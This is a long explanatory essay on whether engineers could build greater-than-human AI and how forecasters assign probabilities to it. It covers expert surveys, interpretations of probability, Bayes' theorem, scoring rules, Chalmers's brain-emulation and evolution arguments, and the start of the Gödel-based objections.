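# Could engineers build a program with greater-than-human intelligence, and can anyone give the odds?

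## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to do what people otherwise do by thinking, such as proving theorems, writing software or planning a journey. Many people in the field hold that a team of engineers could build a program that surpasses human beings at all work of this kind, and that there is a significant chance of it. Some go further. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would exist by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk, who founded a rival company, used the figure "100%" for a system exceeding the intelligence of all humans. (Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes both.)

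A common objection is that nobody has ever built such a program, so any percentage is made up. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because they have records of how many houses burn each year. There are no similar records of civilisations that tried to build a machine more intelligent than themselves.

### Two separate questions

The claim is that engineers could build a program with greater-than-human intelligence and that the chance they will is not small. The objection applies only to the second part. A neuroscientist might hold that the brain is a physical system and that engineers could eventually match and surpass it, but that no method exists for turning this belief into a percentage. A philosopher who thinks no program can ever understand anything, however, can put the odds at zero or very near it.

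These two critics often argue on the same side, but they contradict each other. If odds can come only from past instances, the lack of any counts against "1 per cent" as much as against "50 per cent". An objector who calls the odds unknowable and then calls the event very unlikely is being inconsistent, because "very unlikely" is itself an estimate of the odds.

Other sceptics start from what kind of thing AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet rather than treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A reader could hold this view and give superintelligence a low probability, or decline to estimate one.

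Someone who is unsure whether engineers could build such a program can still give meaningful odds that they will, by multiplying two probabilities. Suppose she is 90% confident that engineers can build it at all, and 50% confident that, if they can, somebody will have done so by 2060. Her odds for 2060 are then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, rather than the 50% she would give if she were sure it was possible.

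### What would count as surpassing human intelligence

The oldest definition still in wide use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good set the bar this high because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that cleared it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". He was also answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would not be worth the cost, but thought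 it "fairly probable" that if one could be built, twice the money would buy ultraintelligence.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed Good's "all" slightly, defining a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field that matters.

Survey respondents need a definition that is easier to picture, and the best-known series of researcher surveys uses *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition drops "greatly" and adds price. A machine that beat every living scientist but cost a million dollars an hour could meet Good's definition but would not count as HLMI. A cheap machine that was only slightly better than human workers at everything would count as HLMI without meeting Good's definition.

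The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, defines two thresholds. A *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. An *artificial superintelligence* must surpass the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional. *Greater-than-human AI*, meaning a system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, falls between the two, since a TED-AI need only match the best humans.

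Two rules follow from the logic of probability alone. If a stricter definition includes all the requirements of a looser one, any machine that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so the stricter one can't be more likely to be met by a given date. A later deadline also can't lower the odds, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

In practice the wording matters even more than these rules require. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The year by which respondents gave even odds was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". HLMI concerns every task and full automation concerns every occupation. Occupations presumably consist of tasks, so much of that 69-year gap looks like an effect of the question and not a belief about machines. Sarma,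 Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. (AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again at the end of 2024, and the HLMI date came forward to 2042.)

Deadlines matter just as much. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave dates for a lesser milestone, the Automated Coder. The term means an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

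| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

For January 2027 all three give 10% or less, and they seem to agree. For January 2030 Lifland gives 50% and Kokotajlo nearly 90%.

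Definitions and deadlines do not explain every disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though these are rough because they combine medians of separate answers.

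By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The definition of TED-AI requires more ability than the panel's definition of AGI (though it sets no limit on cost), and 2028 is eleven years before 2039, yet the odds are higher. News in the six months between the two forecasts explains some of the gap, and the rest is a real difference of opinion about the world.

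### Three readings of "probability"

A person tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with her hand. Most people would say the probability of heads is one half, but that statement can mean at least three things.

On the *frequency* reading, the probability describes a long series of such tosses, about half of which land heads. Strictly, it does not describe this toss. On the *propensity* reading, it describes the strength of a physical tendency to produce heads, which the coin and her way of tossing it have even if nobody ever tosses the coin again. On the *degree of belief* reading, it describes the person's uncertainty. The coin under her hand has already landed, so that uncertainty is, according to Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, a fact about her, not the coin. If a friend has peeked, his probability is 1 or 0 while hers is still one half, and neither is mistaken.

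Philosophers have long tied degrees of belief to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out a version in which a person believes something to degree *p* if *p* is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. For the covered coin and a one-dollar prize, that price is fifty cents. The same encyclopedia recognises another notion, how strongly evidence supports a statement regardless of what anyone believes, as when a detective asks how strongly the clues point to the butler. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) lists five readings of "probability" and concludes that none covers every legitimate use of the word.

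Much of the disagreement over AI depends on which of these meanings a speaker has in mind. "A 40% chance of greater-than-human AI by 2050" has no obvious meaning as a frequency, because the years to 2050 will happen only once. As a propensity, it would describe a tendency of the world's laboratories, chip factories and budgets as they now stand. Such a tendency may exist, but nobody can measure it by running the world again. As a degree of belief, the 40% is easy to understand. It means the speaker thinks forty cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if such an AI exists by 2050. The forecasts quoted above are all degrees of belief.

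### Reference classes, priors and Bayes' theorem

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to estimate its odds. To estimate whether a man of sixty will reach eighty, an actuary looks at earlier men of sixty. But if the man smokes, runs marathons and had a father who died young, each fact puts him in a different class with a different survival rate. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that the right class intuitively depends on all the relevant evidence, and that deciding what is relevant seems to require probabilities already. Choosing a class therefore takes judgement even when there is plenty of data. For greater-than-human AI, the objector complains that there are no past cases to put in the class.

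A *prior* is the probability somebody holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Bayes' theorem gives the probability afterwards. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ P(*E*)

Here P(*E*) is the total probability of seeing the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that greater-than-human AI will arrive before 2030. In November 2026 she reads that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI now helps with the research. She thinks such a report is 60% likely if greater-than-human AI will arrive before 2030, and 20% likely if it won't. The probability that the report appears and the AI arrives by then is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that the report appears and the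 AI doesn't is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Her new probability of arrival before 2030 is therefore 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.16), or about 43%.

A colleague who judges the report in the same way but starts from 2% ends at about 6%. Both have tripled the weight they give to the hypothesis relative to its denial, but their estimates still differ widely. Bayes' theorem determines how much a given piece of evidence should change a person's estimate, but it doesn't supply the starting estimate.

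No evidence can shift a prior of exactly zero, because zero times anything is zero. Gizmodo recounts that Good, who insisted that priors enter into every practical inference, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any turned up. Likewise, a critic who thinks greater-than-human AI is impossible, but would change her mind on meeting one, actually gives it a probability above zero.

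Good's 1965 paper also lists "how to estimate the probabilities of events that have never occurred" among its main difficulties. He was writing about how a machine might retrieve information, not about the odds of building one.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is *calibrated* if her stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance occur. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

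Scoring rules reward both qualities. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *logarithmic score* is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Good's paper uses the same quantity to measure the information in a statement, since a person learns more from hearing something she did not expect. Lower is better on both scores, and a forecaster expects her lowest score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a Brier score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

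One recent forecast shows how the two differ. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model, using the settings of the project's most bullish forecaster, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the factor was about 1.7. Scored as a 4% forecast of an event that happened, this gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.04)², or 0.92, and a logarithmic score of 4.6. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and 1. If the factor had stayed below 1.7, the 4% forecast would have scored almost perfectly, at 0.002 and 0.06.

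The Brier score can never be worse than 1, so if an event happens, forecasts of 4% and 0.1% receive nearly the same penalty (0.92 and 0.998). The logarithmic penalty more than doubles, from 4.6 to 10, and is infinite for a forecast of zero, which parallels the rule against priors of zero.

This example is less clean than an election because the outcome is itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A single miss also can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since one in twenty-five of the events she gives a 4% chance should happen. Testing calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of them among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Forecasters do have records on other subjects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts people as "superforecasters" if they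 came in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or did very well in a similar online contest on geopolitics. How much such a record tells us about their forecasts for a machine that does not yet exist is a matter of judgement.

### What "significant" has meant

"Significant" has no agreed value here and is unrelated to the "statistical significance" of experiments. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls arguing in March 2025 for a "significant chance" of AGI by 2030. A summary attached to *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review of published predictions, gives the usual range as a 10–50% chance, within the next 10 to 40 years, of AI that would transform society.

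People who prepare for crises use a lower threshold and would call even a few per cent significant. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments should plan for thoroughly even if they think it unlikely. At the upper end are the AI Futures Project's 35–65% before 2028 and the expert panel's 80% before 2100, where "significant" means "about even" or "more likely than not".

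Two people may both say there is a "significant chance" that engineers will build a particular machine by a particular date, even if one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 60%. The 5% estimate is much closer to a sceptic's 1% than to 60%.

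## The case that engineers could build it

People who think engineers could build greater-than-human AI usually start with the human brain, which can prove theorems, write software and plan journeys. If the brain is a physical system, then the laws of physics allow a physical system to do these things.

AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) sets out this argument step by step. It begins with the problem that one brain does not quite prove that a machine could do every job as cheaply as human workers, because nobody can do every job. A brain may have room for the knowledge of only one career, in which case a machine that could follow any career would need far more storage and might cost far more. The whole population of brains is better proof, because for any task people do, somebody can do it at the going wage.

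Something can be possible without anyone being able to bring it about on purpose. For example, the water in Niagara Falls moved through one exact sequence of positions over the last ten minutes, so that sequence is possible, but engineers may never be able to repeat it. They could not record where all the water was, and even a small error in the starting positions would soon lead to a different sequence. AI Impacts thinks neither difficulty applies to intelligence, presumably because any arrangement of parts that produces intelligence would be enough. Parents create human brains, but they don't design them, so this is weak evidence that people can build another kind of intelligent system.

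The existence of brains is strong evidence that intelligent machines are possible, but weaker evidence that people can build them. The philosopher David Chalmers tries to support the second claim with arguments about how people might do it.

### Emulating a brain

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the road to superintelligence into stages. Engineers first produce human-level AI, at least as intelligent as an average person. Soon afterwards comes AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, which is roughly what "greater-than-human AI" means here. (Last comes a system as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, but the present question doesn't depend on it.) He offers two arguments for the human-level stage, and the one he trusts more is about copying the brain:

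1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

It follows that there will be human-level AI before long, unless something stops people from using their ability to build it. Chalmers calls any such obstacle a "defeater".

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. The heart and the liver are machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, and that scientists keep getting better at simulating living tissue. The third premise is nearly true by definition, since he measures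 intelligence by behaviour and leaves aside whether the emulation would be conscious.

Critics have attacked every premise. Chalmers answers some of them by pointing out that the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on some exotic quantum process, engineers could build a device that uses the same process. He concedes that human-level AI might be impossible in one case, if a non-physical mind steers the brain and engineers can't reproduce its influence. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

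Laboratories can test only the second premise. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers does. There, a *simulation* matches a system's outputs by any means, while an *emulation* matches them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a woman's diary can imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

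By this standard the field has made progress but is still very far from its goal. The cost of reconstructing one neuron and its connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to pick out single electrical spikes. Researchers also don't know which biological details an emulation must include. The connections between neurons may be nearly enough, or the emulation may also need hormones, individual proteins and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem worldwide.

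The most advanced work is on the fruit fly. *Scientists Use a Brain Map to Predict the Movements of a Virtual Fruit Fly* (Xu, 2026) reports that researchers mapped the 139,255 neurons of a female's brain in 2024 and a male's whole central nervous system in September 2026. One team built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system, guessed what the circuit was for, and trained the model to detect moving objects. The model's predictions of individual neurons' activity agreed with recordings from living flies. This is encouraging for the second premise because it suggests that researchers can use a wiring diagram and a little knowledge of function to infer some of what nobody has measured.

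Other demonstrations deserve less weight. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. A virtual animal can evidently behave correctly with the wrong "brain", because the trained network compensates. In September 2026, members of the public used the new fly map to make virtual flies that played video games, and Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. The maker of one demonstration said it had learned a single music track and could not play others.

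A human brain has up to 100 billion neurons, some 700,000 times as many as the female fly's. Chalmers allows time for this, since by "before long" he means within centuries. When a critic objected that the brain might be too complex, he replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that scientists should be able to simulate cells and their connections well by 2100. He added a century for whatever else inside neurons matters, and another for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The present state of fly research is little evidence against such a long schedule, but it also does little to confirm his estimates for the later centuries.

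### What evolution managed without a designer

Chalmers also argues for human-level AI from the fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means. If evolution could do that, people can probably do it too, and much faster, because unlike evolution they can plan. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier compared the situation with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

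Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument from evolution can be read in two ways. On one reading, engineers will rerun evolution on a computer by letting programs vary and keeping the most intelligent. On the other, intelligence can't be an extremely difficult problem, because a blind process solved it, so engineers will find their own solution.

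Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects, and that nervous systems have been evolving for somewhat less than a billion years. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, using a very simple model that needs 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³, or 10³⁷, operations per second. With cruder or more detailed neuron models, their estimates run from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so at that pace they would need about another century to reach the bottom of the range.

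An engineer could rerun evolution with far less computation than a full simulation would need. She could select directly for intelligence, whereas natural selection also had to produce immune systems, and she could leave out mutations that had always been fatal, which nature kept generating. Shulman and Bostrom say such shortcuts might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good way of telling which. It is therefore unknown how much computation building AI this way would take.

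The argument from the difficulty of the problem avoids this calculation, but it needs a reason from outside biology to think that engineers can solve whatever evolution solved. Both versions also assume that human intelligence was not exceedingly hard for evolution to produce, which may seem obvious given that it happened.

### Luck and observers

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under the first, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce it. Under the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever does. In either case, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, just as a journalist who interviews only lottery winners will find that they all had winning tickets, whatever the odds.

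This is an *observation selection effect*, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to collect the evidence. How much it weakens the evolution argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and philosophers disagree about that.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know all this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

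Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You are certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and have a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of them raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more people exist, so before you learn your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this exactly, making the probability of heads one half.

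The two assumptions give very different results for the evolution of intelligence. Under self-sampling alone, if the group contains only evolved intelligent beings, both the easy and the hard hypothesis predict that every member will come from a planet where evolution succeeded, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so after learning that humans evolved. Self-indication makes the easy hypothesis 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, because the easy hypothesis implies that many more observers like us exist. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis is false.

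Self-indication draws a strong conclusion from the mere fact that we exist, and it has other startling consequences. Under this assumption, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. Some philosophers accept this, and Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to self-indication. For people who don't accept self-indication, the evolution argument needs evidence that the filter could not have produced.

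Some of the evidence comes from other animals. Our existence guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened once among our own ancestors, but not that similar abilities appeared in other lines of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. According to the review *Time in mind* (2026), cuttlefish can remember the circumstances in which they learned something, although their brains are built on a fundamentally different plan from ours. The review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) rates crows and parrots, whose brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, as the equals of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams.

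These cases make it hard to believe that clever animals needed extraordinary luck to evolve from ones with simple nervous systems. But they don't show that the earlier and later steps were likely. Neurons appeared before the octopus line split from ours, so their evolution may have been the lucky step. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though that may be because humans got there first and took the niche. The methods a crow's brain uses may also not scale up, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general reasoner. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) even questions the popular idea that general-purpose intelligence has evolved repeatedly, in brain regions that act as all-purpose computers.

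The timing of evolution seems at first to favour the sceptic. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter observed that the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a planet, so it would be odd if the two were about the same length. If evolution typically needed much less time, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically needs much more, and that Earth was lucky. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model and reaches a similar result, that the expected time for the key transitions probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

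Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, offer another explanation for why humans evolved so late. The surface of the early Earth may have been unfit for complex cells, animals and people, so each could evolve only after conditions changed. On this account, human evolution did not require extraordinary luck. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model.

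Even if Carter is right, the consequences for AI are milder than they look. In his model, evolution had to get through a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the planet lasts. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. In their attempts, every hard lock takes about the same time to open, even if one of them would normally take a million years, and about that much time is left at the end. The Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, with a little over a billion left, which suggests around five hard steps and makes hundreds very unlikely.

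The implications for AI depend on which steps those were. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates as the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals with many cells, and *Homo sapiens*. Engineers can skip the first four, since they already have electricity and silicon. If intelligent life is extremely rare in the universe because complex cells are rare, that would be almost no evidence about how hard AI is to build. The fifth candidate, the origin of *Homo sapiens*, should worry engineers. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the lock-picking model that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees', but even one could be enough to make AI very hard to build.

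Shulman and Bostrom judge that the evolutionary record gives the evolution argument perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption and strong support under the self-indication assumption. In his reply, Chalmers accepted enough of the criticism to give the evolution argument "a secondary role", behind the argument from brain emulation.

### From human-level to greater-than-human

Chalmers argues that engineers who reach human-level AI will soon be able to go beyond it if they got there by an *extendible method*, which is a way of producing intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Most of this is true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on whether the first method to reach human level will be extendible.

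Some methods of creating human-level intelligence aren't extendible, meaning that improving them wouldn't produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one example, since parents can't improve the procedure to get a genius. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more exact copy of an ordinary brain. This is a problem for Chalmers, who relies on emulation more than any other route. He replies that emulations would still help people find an extendible method, because researchers could run them faster than real brains, modify them, and do experiments on them that nobody could do on a living person.

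Other methods look extendible from the start. Programmers can nearly always improve a program. If engineers reach human level through machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data or experience, they can improve the learning procedure and let it run longer. Today's leading AI systems are built with machine learning, so if one reached human level, its makers would already have ways to try to improve it.

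The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered that this step needs only a small, finite extension. A method that stopped improving at 5% above the best human minds would still produce greater-than-human AI. Such limits are a much more serious problem for the later claim that this system would design something vastly more intelligent than itself.

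### Why the human level need not be a ceiling

The extension would fail if humans were already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit. Natural selection doesn't maximize intelligence. A larger brain needs more food, takes longer to mature and has to fit through the birth canal, and a small improvement in thinking may not have outweighed these disadvantages. Engineers don't face these constraints, because they can fill a warehouse with computers and run them from a power station.

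AI Impacts argues that many tasks, such as playing Go, leave plenty of room above human performance. It accepts that people are near the ceiling for some others. Nobody can beat a perfect noughts and crosses player, and superhuman skill in choosing lunch from a menu would bring little benefit. Even so, a machine might do these simple tasks faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts says it has not seen anybody work through the full range of tasks carefully, so this part of the case rests on examples.

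The physical differences are easier to measure. The figures below come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, by way of AI Impacts.

| | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | Hundreds at most | About 2 billion |
| Speed of signals | Some hundreds of metres per second | 300 million metres per second |
| Size | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Endurance | Tires in hours, declines over decades | No need for either |
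| Copying | No way to duplicate a trained brain | Much easier to edit and duplicate |

Chips run through about ten million times as many cycles per second as neurons, but a machine couldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because a neuron does more in one cycle than a chip's simplest component does. By the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom use, simulating a neuron for one second takes from about 1,000 to more than a million operations, depending on the level of detail, and a very detailed model takes thousands of times more. Machines have room to be faster than brains, but we can't tell from the gap in cycles how much of that room an intelligent program could use.

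A program's least disputable advantage may be that it can be copied. Once it has learned to do something, its owners can run as many copies as their computers can handle, whereas when a surgeon retires, her hospital has to train another from the beginning, which takes many years.

Speed and numbers alone could also be enough. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. Even if a human could have had each of its thoughts, the being would be far beyond any human or human institution. A program could therefore greatly surpass us even if there were a strict limit on the quality of thought.

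*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, quotes two objections from the computer designer Jeff Hawkins. He argues that computers can only get so big and so fast, and that intelligence consists largely of training and experience, which take time however good the hardware is. The replies are that the physical limits lie far above the human level, and that many copies of a system could learn in different places at once and share the results. Hawkins has a strong point about runaway growth, which is what he was objecting to, but neither objection gives a reason why progress should stop at the level of the best humans.

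### From possible to likely

AI Impacts ends its argument with incentives, because something feasible may still never be built. It argues that a machine that did most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, and that its makers could expect to keep a substantial part of that value, as sellers of other software do. AI Impacts calls this step relatively uncertain, because legal or social penalties could cancel the reward. Overall, it concludes that superhuman AI "appears to be very likely to be created at some point".

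The verdict applies to a slightly lower threshold than greater-than-human AI. AI Impacts defines "superhuman" AI as a set of systems that together match people at virtually every task and substantially surpass them at some. Showing that AI could substantially surpass people at virtually all tasks requires the further argument that human ability is not a ceiling for most kinds of work.

Chalmers's conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, which he sorts into two kinds. *Situational* defeaters are circumstances that prevent people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. *Motivational* defeaters are reasons not to use it. People might lose interest in building such a system or be afraid to, and governments might forbid it. He considers motivational defeaters more likely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at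 West Point, they agreed that their government would probably not try to prevent such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

He does not count every obstacle as a defeater, because that would make his claim about greater-than-human AI true whatever happened. If engineers try hard for centuries, with money and in peace, and still fail because the problem is too difficult for them, he is wrong.

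None of these premises contains a date or a percentage. The person from earlier multiplied 90%, her chance that greater-than-human AI is possible at all, by 50%, her chance that it will exist by 2060 if it is possible. The arguments from brains and evolution support the 90%, though no better than they support 80% or 97%. They barely support the 50%, which depends on how quickly researchers advance and whether anyone stops them. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", but he did not derive this from his premises, which would be just as true if the work took until 2300.

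## The case that it cannot be built, or not by known methods

The person who put the odds for 2060 at 45% had first set aside 10% for the possibility that engineers can't build greater-than-human AI at all. Several writers think that 10% should be much higher, and a few think it should be 100%. Some of their arguments, if sound, would show that no program can ever match the human mind, while others would show only that today's methods are not enough, and somebody might still find better ones.

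Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the objections to language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from text to predict what comes next. Some critics hold that an ability is *uncomputable*, meaning that no program could have it. Others hold that it is *intractable*, meaning that a program would need an astronomical amount of time, or *unlearnable*, meaning that language models can't acquire it from any feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of objections amount to claims of unlearnability, even when they seem to claim something stronger. If he is right, these objections count against one method, not against every possible machine.

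This matters for the odds. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of greater-than-human AI by 2060 if all the arguments below fail, and gives one of them a 10% chance of being sound. Her overall odds are then:

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × (her odds if the argument is sound)

If the argument shows that nobody can ever build it, the second term is zero and the total stays at 45%. If it rules out only today's methods, and she gives another method a 20% chance of succeeding by 2060, the total is 47%.

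### Gödel's theorem

A *formal system* is a set of axioms together with rules of proof that a machine could apply. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. For any such system, he showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to "this system does not prove *G*". If the system proved *G*, it would also prove the denial of *G*, and so be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove *G*, which makes *G* true.

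The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his claim that a machine is essentially a "concrete instantiation of a formal system". He reasoned that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is therefore a statement the machine can't produce as true, but which a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

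The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a version that doesn't require anyone to inspect the machine. Suppose I am some program *F*. I trust my own mathematical reasoning, so I should trust *F*, and also *F*′, which is *F* plus the assumption that I am *F*. If *F*′ is trustworthy, its Gödel statement is true, and I can see this by the reasoning just given. *F*′ can't prove that statement, but it should be able to prove everything I can work out from the assumption that I am *F*. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*, whichever program *F* may be.

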